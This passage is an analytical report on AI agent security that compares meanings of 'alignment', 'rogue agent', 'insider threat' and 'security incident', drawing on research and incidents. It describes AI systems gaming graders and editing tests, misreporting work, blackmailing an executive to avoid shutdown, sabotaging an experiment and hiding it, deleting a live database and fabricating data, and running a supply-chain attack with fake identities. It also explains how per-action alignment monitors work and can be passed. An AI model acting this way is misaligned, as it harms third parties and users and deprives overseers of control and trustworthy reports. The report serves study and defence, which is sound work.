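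The guidance follows the research most closely when it discusses deception. It warns that agents may behave differently when they appear to be under evaluation, misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal vulnerabilities they have found. It suggests that one cause is that designers optimise agents to do well on key tests. The warning about concealed vulnerabilities puts a research concern in terms that matter to security teams, because a company that uses an agent to look for flaws in its software depends on the agent to report them.

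In the scenario that introduces the section, an organisation gives an agent broad permissions to install software patches, and a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both. By the researchers' definition, nothing is wrong with the agent's goals, because it did what it was asked. The organisation's mistake was to let the agent delete logs at the request of someone outside the privileged IT group. The single sentence about uptime illustrates goal misalignment better than this scenario does.

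### "Alignment" as a check on each action

Security engineers have meanwhile given "alignment" their own meaning. In spring 2025 Meta released LlamaFirewall, a free set of safeguards for agents that includes a tool called AlignmentCheck. The tool uses a second model to compare the agent's reasoning and proposed actions with what the user asked for, and raises an alert if the agent seems to have drifted. Meta tested it on AgentDojo, the same simulated workplaces that CAISI used, where it cut the success rate of planted instructions by more than 80%.

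Google announced a similar safeguard for the agent in its Chrome browser in December 2025. When the agent proposes an action, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether it serves the user's stated goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so an attacker's text on the page can't directly influence it. For example, if a user asks for a recipe and the agent tries to open her bank's website, the action clearly doesn't serve her goal, and the critic should veto it.

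Both tools are sensible defences against hijacking, but in both, alignment means that one action matches one request. Researchers use the word for a property of the model that shows in its behaviour across many situations, including ones where nobody has said exactly what they want. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can therefore fail AlignmentCheck even if its model has no unintended goals of its own.

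An agent can also pass the check and still be misaligned. Suppose a user asks Chrome's agent to find and book the cheapest refundable flight to Lisbon. The agent looks at two airlines, books a refundable ticket and reports that it compared ten. The critic has nothing to veto, because every action on the web serves the stated goal and the falsehood is in the report to the user. If the model does this regularly because its training rewarded thorough-sounding reports more reliably than thorough work, researchers would call it misaligned.

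Programming gives a second example. Højmark and colleagues describe two models that Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, trained to write code. The training rewarded any solution that passed a set of automatic tests, and both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. If a programmer asks such a model to "get the tests passing", editing the tests satisfies the wording of the request. A careful checking model might still flag this, particularly if it can read the agent's reasoning, as AlignmentCheck can. But it would have to infer what the programmer wanted beyond that wording, and the agent's reasoning might not mention the plan.

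The most difficult case is a model that behaves well because it expects to be checked. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" for any process that scores a model's behaviour, including monitors of a model in use. AlignmentCheck and the critic are graders in this sense. A model whose real aim is to satisfy graders would choose actions that pass their checks, so its record would look excellent.

### Evidence that training can teach a model to please its grader

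Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, call this tendency *reward-seeking*. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. It is hard to observe because a model aiming for reward and one aiming to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed accordingly.

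The method works as follows:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about an invented world. In one world OpenAI's grader rewards a certain style of code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style.
2. The researchers train a copy of the model on these documents until it absorbs the claims as background knowledge. They train a second copy on documents in which the grader and the leadership have swapped preferences.
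3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, with no reminder of the documents in the instructions.
4. The researchers compare how often each copy uses the style. If the style follows the grader's supposed preference from one copy to the other, the model is siding with the grader.

In early trials, the researchers told models what only one party wanted, and the models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that wrote code in the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please its users. Giving the grader and another party opposing preferences removes that explanation.

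The researchers express the difference on a logarithmic scale, so that a change near 0% or 100% is not lost:

gap = logit(rate when the grader wants the behaviour) − logit(rate when the grader wants the opposite)

Logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A gap of zero means the two copies behave alike, and a positive gap means the model leans towards the grader.

The researchers first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests but did poorly on the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

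They then applied it to four snapshots from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The snapshots came from a run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The run was meant to improve ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the rival was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those rivals against each other, the gap changed little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authorities in general. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short programming problems but uncertain on some longer ones.

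Most of the measurements concerned harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, but one experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. A late snapshot of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, compared with 40% and 24% for an early snapshot. In log-odds, the gap is about 4.2 for the late snapshot and 0.7 for the early one. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

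The late snapshot broke the promise about as often before it was given any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught the model to lie. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. This is also worrying, because the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so the model became honest to satisfy the grader and went against what it believed its developers wanted.

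Nobody had attacked these models. The researchers planted false beliefs in them to reveal a tendency that had developed during ordinary capability training. The results from Redwood's two models point in the same direction. On one feature of coding style, the average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 for the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently noticed that Kimi K2.5 took up the habit less strongly.

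All of the study's evidence about growth over time comes from one training run of one family of models, and the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI sold. Most tasks were short. The extra training on documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check for. Højmark and colleagues could not rule out that an authority they did not include, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, influences the models more than the grader does.

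Newer models show related behaviour without planted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This access was a loss of confidentiality, which the model then hid. Both CAISI's third category and the agencies' section on deceptive behaviour would cover the episode.

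The study is also relevant to OpenAI's Model Spec, which has been based on faithfulness to human intent since October 2026. This standard is much closer to Christiano's idea of alignment than to a check on each action. A faithful agent would leave security updates on even if the administrator had mentioned only uptime. It would also tell the traveller that it had looked at two airlines, because honesty is another of the Model Spec's basic values.

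The Model Spec states what OpenAI wants, much as the invented documents stated what its leadership wanted. To train a model to follow it, OpenAI has to score the model's answers, and the model may learn to satisfy the scoring instead. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against deception carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter, which might help. The o3 snapshots had no safety training of any kind, so they cannot be used to test whether it does. A fairer test would be to repeat the promise experiment on a model trained under the new Model Spec and check whether it still keeps its promises when it believes the grader would prefer that it break them.

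## Rogue agents and insider threats

The word "rogue" has at least four meanings in writing on AI agents. They differ on whether an attacker must be involved and on whether the word describes an agent or a single action. For example, some o3 snapshots broke a promise to their supervisor, though nobody had attacked them. A journalist might call these snapshots rogue AI, and OWASP might agree, but the Five Eyes agencies would not.

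### Four meanings of "rogue"

"Rogue agents" is the last entry, ASI10, in OWASP's Top 10 for agents. OWASP defines them as malicious or compromised agents that deviate from their intended function or authorised scope. When they announced the list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues summed up the risk as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". An attack can start the deviation, but the entry is about the loss of control that follows, whatever the cause. In one of OWASP's examples, which involves no attacker, agents told to cut cloud costs learn that deleting the backups saves the most money. This example fits poorly with the phrase "malicious or compromised", which suggests an attacker, because the agents are not compromised and few people would call them malicious.

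The Five Eyes agencies in effect treat a rogue agent as one that an attacker has compromised. Under the heading "rogue agents", the Australian Signals Directorate describes a single compromised agent that spreads false information to other agents or exploits their trust. It lists only attacks as possible causes, such as credential theft and tampering with the supply chain. The agencies class this as a structural risk, one that comes from the connections between agents, and cover misalignment and deception under behaviour risks. They also recommend reading OWASP's agentic list, which uses the same heading with a different meaning.

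In a 2025 paper on agent security, Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive of Google apply "rogue" to actions, describing "rogue actions" as unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour by an agent. They treat prompt injection as a major cause but also include simple misunderstandings. If a user asks an agent to email Mike about a project and it picks the wrong Mike, it may reveal confidential information without any attacker involved. In this usage, a generally reliable agent can take one rogue action and then return to normal work.

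Alignment researchers usually use "rogue" to mean something much more serious, an AI that has escaped its developers' control and pursues its own aims. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote in 2023 about autonomous systems that could do catastrophic harm to a large part of humanity. He thought developers might create one accidentally by giving it a badly chosen goal, or someone might build one on purpose, so a rogue AI doesn't require a malicious person. The press also applies the word to less serious behavior, as in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, which is about agents that overstepped the limits of a test without breaking out of it.

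### The Replit database deletion

OWASP's example of a rogue agent is the "Replit meltdown". In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose customers program by describing what they want. According to the account he posted at the time, he had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. When he asked why, it replied that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". It also told him that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked when he tried it.

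Earlier in the project, the agent had filled a database with some 4,000 invented people and reported false test results, although Lemkin had told it repeatedly, in capital letters, not to make up data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything.

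The deletion was possible because the agent had excess permission. The freeze was only an instruction in the chat and did not change the agent's access to the live database. If the test and live databases had been separate, the same command would have destroyed only test data. The agent probably ran the command in error. It met an unexpected result and tried to repair it, much as the PocketOS agent did nine months later.

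The invented people and false test results are harder to explain as errors. The agent kept producing them after clear orders to stop, and they made the work look more complete than it was. That would be consistent with a habit learned in training, which researchers would call misalignment, though one customer's posts cannot establish it. The false statement about the rollback was probably a mistake, since it made the damage look worse and did nothing to finish the task.

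The deletion made the headlines, but the fabrications are the better reason to use OWASP's label. The four definitions give these results:

| Whose usage | Is an attacker necessary? | Does Replit fit? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, "rogue agents" | No, despite the wording | Yes, as OWASP's own example |
| Five Eyes agencies, "rogue agents" | Yes, in effect | No, because nobody had compromised the agent |
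| Google, "rogue actions" | No | Yes, the deletion was unintended and harmful |
| Alignment researchers, "rogue AI" | No | No, because Lemkin and Replit could stop the agent at any time |

### Human insiders and artificial ones

Security teams already had a term for harm from inside an organisation, *insider threat*, which CISA defines as the potential for an insider to use authorised access, or an understanding of the organisation, to harm it. The insider need not intend the harm. A payroll clerk might sell salary records, email them to the wrong address, or type her password into a fake login page, letting a stranger in. A firewall is little help in any of these cases because the clerk's login is valid and her activity looks normal in the logs.

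Writers on AI have borrowed the term "insider threat" and use it in two ways. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an outsider can use a compromised agent as an insider threat, exploiting its legitimate access to steal data or disable defences while it seems to work normally. Such an agent resembles an employee who gives away a password. In June 2025, Anthropic used the term for a model that harms the organisation it works for in pursuit of its own aims, which is more like an employee who sells company records.

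Like human insiders, both kinds of agent have access, trust and knowledge. An email agent has a valid login, and people act on its messages without checking each one. It also has, or can look up, information about where the valuable data is and which checks nobody performs. Some of the usual defences against insiders, such as narrow permissions and a second approval for large payments, therefore apply to agents as well.

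Motive is less useful for identifying rogue agents than for identifying human insiders. Companies look out for employees with debts or grievances, but a hijacked agent has no motive of its own, and a misaligned model's aims don't produce warning signs such as debt. The model may only be trying to finish the task it was assigned. Deterrence is harder still. An employee who considers selling records risks dismissal and prison, but nobody can prosecute a model, and in Anthropic's experiments the threat of replacement made some models more likely to do harm.

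A model can also run as thousands of identical copies. Dismissing a dishonest clerk removes the problem, but a flaw in a model is present in every copy, including those at other companies. A second copy is a poor reviewer of the first because it may make the same mistake or share the same aim. However, investigators can run a copy from the moment before the model acted, change one fact and see what it does, which is impossible with a clerk.

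### The blackmail experiments of June 2025

Aengus Lynch and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, the model handles email for a fictional firm and is instructed to advance American industrial competitiveness. Emails in the inbox show that an executive plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day and is having an affair. In 100 trials per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

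The researchers then varied the models' reasons for blackmail. Some models blackmailed the executive when they faced replacement but had no quarrel with the company's direction. Some also did so when the company's new direction conflicted with their goal but nobody planned to replace them. With neither pressure, models almost never blackmailed him. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the rate but not to zero. In other scenarios, models leaked confidential designs to a competitor, and most of them cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved an executive trapped in a server room. The researchers called that last scenario extremely contrived.

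They also acknowledged weaknesses in the design. The scenarios closed off milder options, which pushed the model to choose between failure and harm. The affair and the shutdown appeared close together in a short inbox, so a model trained on many novels might have treated the affair as something the plot required it to use. The results also depended on whether the model appeared to treat the situation as real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. If these remarks accurately reflect what the model was responding to, a test that looks artificial could make a model seem safer than it is.

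Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) criticised this kind of research in July 2025. They compared it to studies from the 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language, and said it relied on striking anecdotes, lacked control conditions and too readily described models as having desires. The criticism about controls applies less to the blackmail study, which removed each pressure in turn. But its 96% rate came from one carefully constructed inbox, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. The study showed that models could act like malicious insiders without an attacker, but it could not show how often this would happen.

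### Later simulations and a case outside the laboratory

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They searched for new failures because good results on a published scenario may not carry over to new ones, and they ran each new agent scenario 20 times per model.

One scenario has all the elements of an insider case. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays a research agent at an AI company that has spent two months on a project and become the project's unofficial technical lead. It objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, and the project leader overrules it. In one run, Gemini found that the training program would load a local file without checking it. It put a file of zeros in that file's place, which cancelled the experiment's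 effect, and then reported a normal, successful training run. It admitted the change only when the leader asked whether the approved files had been used.

Gemini interfered in 19 of the 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the ten other models never did in 200 runs, although many of them openly blocked or altered the experiment. An engineer who openly interfered without permission would be insubordinate, but the team would know about it. Gemini also said more often than any other model that it might be in a test. It was only slightly more likely to hide its interference in the runs where it said so, and there are too few runs to tell whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

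The researchers also tested agents working for a corrupt boss, as human insiders sometimes do. A fictional founder who is closing his company has taken $35,000 from its accounts, and he asks the agent on his laptop to tidy up the records. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records that could be used as evidence in every run and Claude Opus 4.8 in one of 20. GPT-5.5 did so in 13, but in other runs it disobeyed the founder and warned the investors. It is unclear which behaviour makes it the insider threat, because falsifying the records harmed the investors and warning them betrayed the founder, who had given it access to his files. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models both favour refusing to continue over either of these.

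Lynch and colleagues also found evidence that copies make unreliable reviewers. They asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on moral grounds, such as an order to help run a surveillance system. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. The rate fell to 17% when the researchers reversed the stated consequence but kept the transcripts the same. Models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave the wrong label between 1% and 14% of the time under the original instructions.

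The gap between companies may be misleading, because the researchers chose refusals on subjects that Claude models treat as morally important. The change within each Claude model is more convincing. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7%, largely because the model declined to label most transcripts. A company that uses Claude to check Claude should therefore give the checker a way to decline and avoid telling it the consequences of its answer.

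All of these rates come from scenarios that the researchers refined to produce failures, sometimes against particular models. The researchers also cite a case from outside the laboratory. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. As in the blackmail scenario, the agent put pressure on one person, but it had no privileged access to matplotlib, so it was not an insider there.

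### Claude Mythos 5 and the open-source maintainer

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking abilities of seven models with a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent tries to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given the agents internet access, mainly to let them download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the same conditions. Anthropic's ordinary products do not offer Mythos 5 in this form.

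In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to enter the simulated network by permitted means. It then concluded that the target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the victim will later install. It chose a project belonging to a real developer with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 opened an account through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, submitted a change containing malicious code, and created several fake identities to press for the change to be approved.

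Another developer examined the change and warned that it was malicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. It also complained, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). The change was never approved, and the run ended only when the agent reached its text limit. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

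AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions it later counted, 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the actions from succeeding.

AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly barred the agent from the network it needed, so the task looked impossible without breaking a rule. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to attack outsiders, because it didn't think models with alignment training needed that instruction. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Excess permission made the attacks possible and a hard task encouraged them, but these factors do not explain the fake identities,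 which nobody had suggested.

XenoSpectrum's account of Anthropic's findings says that in six of the other eight Mythos 5 runs, the agent repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's statement in August that no agent had tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems. The two accounts may differ over what counts as AISI's own systems, or AISI may have learned more after August.

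### Replaying the attack

In the original run, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, the attack resulted from a factual mistake. The belief would have been more excusable in the four other incidents that Anthropic reviewed, where testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. AISI had given Mythos 5 no such assurance.

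*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the belief by replaying the run. When an agent's work grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. The investigators, from AISI, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program imitated the internet. In separate copies of the same situation, they asked the model directly whether an attack would hurt anyone.

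With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When it resumed the task with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 trials. The investigators then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which usually stopped the model, though it still continued in three of 25 trials. If the model had made an honest mistake about the maintainer, the facts about the harm would have stopped it without the order.

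Järviniemi and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, in which a model settles on whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a project file with instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a fictional world. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones. They found no equally bad argument that the maintainer was real.

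The replay begins when the attack is already under way, so it shows how readily the model stops rather than how often it starts. The gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on what they are asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said a real person would be harmed. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all of them Claude. The training explanation is a hypothesis, because AISI did not have details of how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

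To find out how often models start such attacks, the investigators built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
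| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model wrote, correctly, that its tools' responses were fabricated. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it looks because the model's main stated reason for not going ahead was practical difficulty. Opus 5 and the later Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

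The later Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved better because they suspected a test. Both explanations could be true, and a test that the newer models don't recognise would help show how much each factor contributed. AISI is working on more realistic simulations.

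### Mythos 5 under the four definitions

Mythos 5 fits OWASP's description of a rogue agent better than Replit's agent does. It left its authorised scope on its own initiative, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had compromised it, so under a strict reading of ASI10, it counts as a rogue agent only if it was malicious. Its actions were malicious, but the investigators think its motive was probably to finish the task.

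Under the Five Eyes usage, Mythos 5 was not rogue, because no attacker had taken it over. The agencies would class what it did as goal misalignment and deceptive behaviour. Mythos 5 also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to find. If one of those tools had obeyed, it would have counted as a rogue agent under the agencies' heading, but Mythos 5, the attacker, would not.

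Under Google's definition, the unsanctioned actions were rogue actions whatever the model believed about the maintainer, because AISI did not intend them and they were at least potentially harmful. This definition is the easiest of the four to apply soon after an incident, since it does not require establishing the agent's motives or finding an attacker.

Mythos 5's behaviour was misaligned by AISI's (2026) definition, under which an aligned model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it is given. Mythos 5 also carried on despite human opposition, which is part of what alignment researchers fear from a rogue AI. But it was not a rogue AI in Bengio's sense. It did not break out of its sandbox, and AISI shut it down without difficulty.

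The insider comparison fits only in part. AISI trusted Mythos 5 with an internet connection, and the model misused it, but the main victim was a stranger who had never given it access to anything. The nearest human case is an employee who uses the office network to defraud people elsewhere. The comparison is weakest when copies of the same model are running. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. An employer who finds such notes from a dishonest employee has to worry about who might read them, but in this case the most likely readers were agents that AISI was already running.

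## What counts as a security incident when no one attacked

AISI published its account of Mythos 5's actions as an *Incident Report*, although nobody had attacked AISI. In the United States, whether such an event counts as a security incident depends on a definition that Congress enacted in 2014 for federal agencies and that NIST recommends to other organisations. Anthropic and Microsoft say the definition does not fit an agent that does harm with access somebody gave it. It covers more of these cases than Anthropic acknowledges, but it groups failures that need different remedies under one name.

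### The two clauses of the legal definition

The definition is in section 3552 of Title 44, among the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) for federal information security. An occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two clauses:

- A harm clause covers anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a computer system.
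- A policy clause covers "a violation or imminent threat of violation" of the law, of security policies or procedures, or of rules on acceptable use.

Neither clause mentions an attacker or requires intent. The harm clause does require that the event endanger one of the three security properties and happen without "lawful authority", a phrase the section does not define.

NIST uses the definition in its guide to handling incidents, Special Publication 800-61. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) quotes both clauses in its introduction and glossary. It is written for organisations of any size in any sector.

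The guide defines an event as anything observable that involves computers, such as a login attempt. An adverse event is one with a bad consequence, whatever the cause, including a power failure. The guide covers only adverse events that may affect cybersecurity, and most of those are not incidents. Monitoring tools collect possible incidents, analysts study them, and the organisation declares an incident when a case meets its own preset criteria. Two companies using the same legal definition can therefore treat the same event differently.

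The PocketOS deletion fits the harm clause fairly well. The company lost access to its data, and according to the founder, nobody had given the agent the token it used. An incident is harder to classify when the agent uses only the access it was meant to have.

### Anthropic's argument, step by step

Anthropic made its case to CAISI in March 2026. The argument has four steps:

1. NIST's documents on securing AI systems cover outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse it.
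2. An agent can work properly, stay within its permissions and pursue the user's goal, and still do harm by a route the user never meant to authorise.
3. Such an agent arguably acts with lawful authority, and the harm often lies in what it does in the world rather than in the state of any data. It therefore falls outside the definition of an incident.
4. NIST's frameworks have no category for this kind of failure, and without a definition nobody can build measurements or standards for it.

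Anthropic considers each document's scope reasonable but objects to what the documents collectively leave out. It wants "shared vocabulary" that would let developers and their customers compare failures across systems. It does not ask for a precise test, because whether an agent's action counts as a failure often depends on the setting, the user's actual intent and the consequences.

Anthropic calls harm by an uncompromised agent "the central case" for agents that take consequential actions, but it supports this with three hypothetical examples and no count of real ones. Anthropic also has an interest in describing failures this way, since a failure "where nothing malfunctioned" sounds better for the company that sold the agent than a defect would. However, a company that only wanted to avoid blame would be unlikely to ask the government to name and measure the problem.

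Microsoft made a similar complaint in its filing, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that does not sell agents, points to the same difficulty in its comment, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. It proposes ways to detect, stop and report an agent that departs from its authorised purpose "even when its credentials are valid".

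### What four NIST documents leave out

Apart from the Generative AI Profile, Anthropic's argument rests on four NIST documents, and its account of their scope is largely accurate.

The first is AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks that Vassilev, Hamin and four co-authors published in March 2025. They acknowledge that flaws in design and implementation can cause failures, such as inaccuracy, "outside the context of adversarial use", but they exclude those flaws from the taxonomy. The index includes the phrase "misaligned outputs", but in a list of attacks.

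The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, second public draft, 2025) deals with people who misuse powerful models, for example to build weapons. It defines misuse as deliberate and excludes accidental harm to public safety in a footnote. Its definition of a powerful model includes models that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. So the drafters recognized a model's own deception as a dangerous ability, but the risk they set out to manage was that a person would use it.

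*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, covers the development of models but not their deployment or operation. According to a summary by the Printer Working Group (2024), an industry body that sets printing standards, development runs from gathering data to building the model into other software, and includes evaluation. A lab following these practices could therefore look for overreach, but a company running the finished agent would find little in them about what to do when the agent oversteps.

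Anthropic is right about the sample incidents in SP 800-61. All seven follow the words "an attacker", and they range from ransomware to a vendor's tampered software. But Nelson and colleagues offer them as examples, not as limits on what the term covers. Anthropic is less fair in describing the advice on detection as aimed at unauthorised access, stolen credentials and odd network traffic. The same advice recommends watching for "deviations from expected activity", and Nelson and colleagues add that an anomaly may have a benign cause. Their glossary also leaves room for an incident without an attacker, because it describes a vulnerability as a weakness that something may "accidentally trigger", causing a security incident.

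The references between documents are the best support for Anthropic's complaint. In slides for a 2025 forum, Vassilev (2025) separated adversarial risks from "inherent" ones, such as errors and implementation flaws, and wrote that other standards address the inherent ones. The first standard he listed, SP 800-218A, stops before deployment. AI 800-1 refers readers with other risks to the AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile, from which NIST had already dropped misalignment as a named risk. An operator whose agent has overstepped could follow either reference without finding the problem described.

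However, Anthropic goes too far in attributing the same assumption to all of NIST's work. SP 800-61 takes its definition of a threat from NIST's general guide to risk assessment, which also covers human error and equipment failure. The gap is more in the documents written for AI and the examples incident teams learn from than in NIST's basic definitions.

### Three examples under each clause

Anthropic's three examples come out differently when each clause is applied separately:

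| What the agent does | Does it endanger a security property? | Does it lack lawful authority? | Does it break a law or policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes more email than the user meant | Yes, if wanted messages are lost | Probably not, since the user's words covered them | Only if somebody had a duty to keep the messages |
| Has no email access, so sends a message by editing a calendar invitation | Probably not, unless the message was confidential | Depends on why it had no email access | Yes, if a policy limits how agents may contact people |
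| Is barred from the HR system, so works out salaries from other files | Arguably, confidentiality | Depends on what the bar was meant to protect | Yes, if a policy limits who may learn salaries |

In the email case, the agent deleted messages that met either of the user's two conditions, when the user meant only those that met both. The loss harmed the user, but the agent had permission to delete mail and followed a natural reading of the request. The policy clause makes such a loss an incident only in special cases, such as when a law firm must keep a client's correspondence. Under this interpretation, a private person who loses family emails has not suffered an incident.

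Whether the calendar case counts as a security incident depends on why the agent had no email access. If the owner hadn't got round to connecting the account, the agent found a harmless substitute, and the owner may even be pleased. But if an administrator withheld email to stop the agent from contacting staff, the agent defeated a safeguard by using a text field that nobody had thought of as a way to send messages. The agent's action and the log entry are identical in both cases.

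Anthropic's reading of the law is weakest in the salary case. The agent combined budget documents, public information and offer letters from shared storage. Anthropic sees no technical breach of confidentiality, because the agent was allowed to read every document. But the statute defines confidentiality as preserving "authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", including those that protect personal privacy, and does not tie those restrictions to individual files. If the company barred the agent from the HR system to keep pay secret, the agent bypassed an authorised restriction without opening a forbidden file.

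NIST already accepts this reasoning when there is an attacker. AI 100-2 lists membership inference as a privacy compromise. In that attack, someone queries a model to find out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Each query may be permitted, but the answers together can reveal private information. It would be odd to call the same kind of deduction harmless just because an agent made it while trying to help.

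The offer letters should not have been in shared storage, where any employee could have used them to make the same calculation, though more slowly. A security team might reasonably record the storage as the weakness and the agent's deduction as the event that exposed it.

### Policy, authority and intent

Anthropic quoted only the harm clause, but the policy clause follows in the same sentence on the page Anthropic cites, and it removes much of the legal gap. If a company's policy says "agents may contact staff only through approved channels," the calendar edit is an incident, and neither Congress nor NIST has to act first. The policy clause applies to an occurrence that amounts to a violation, and does not specify that a person must commit it.

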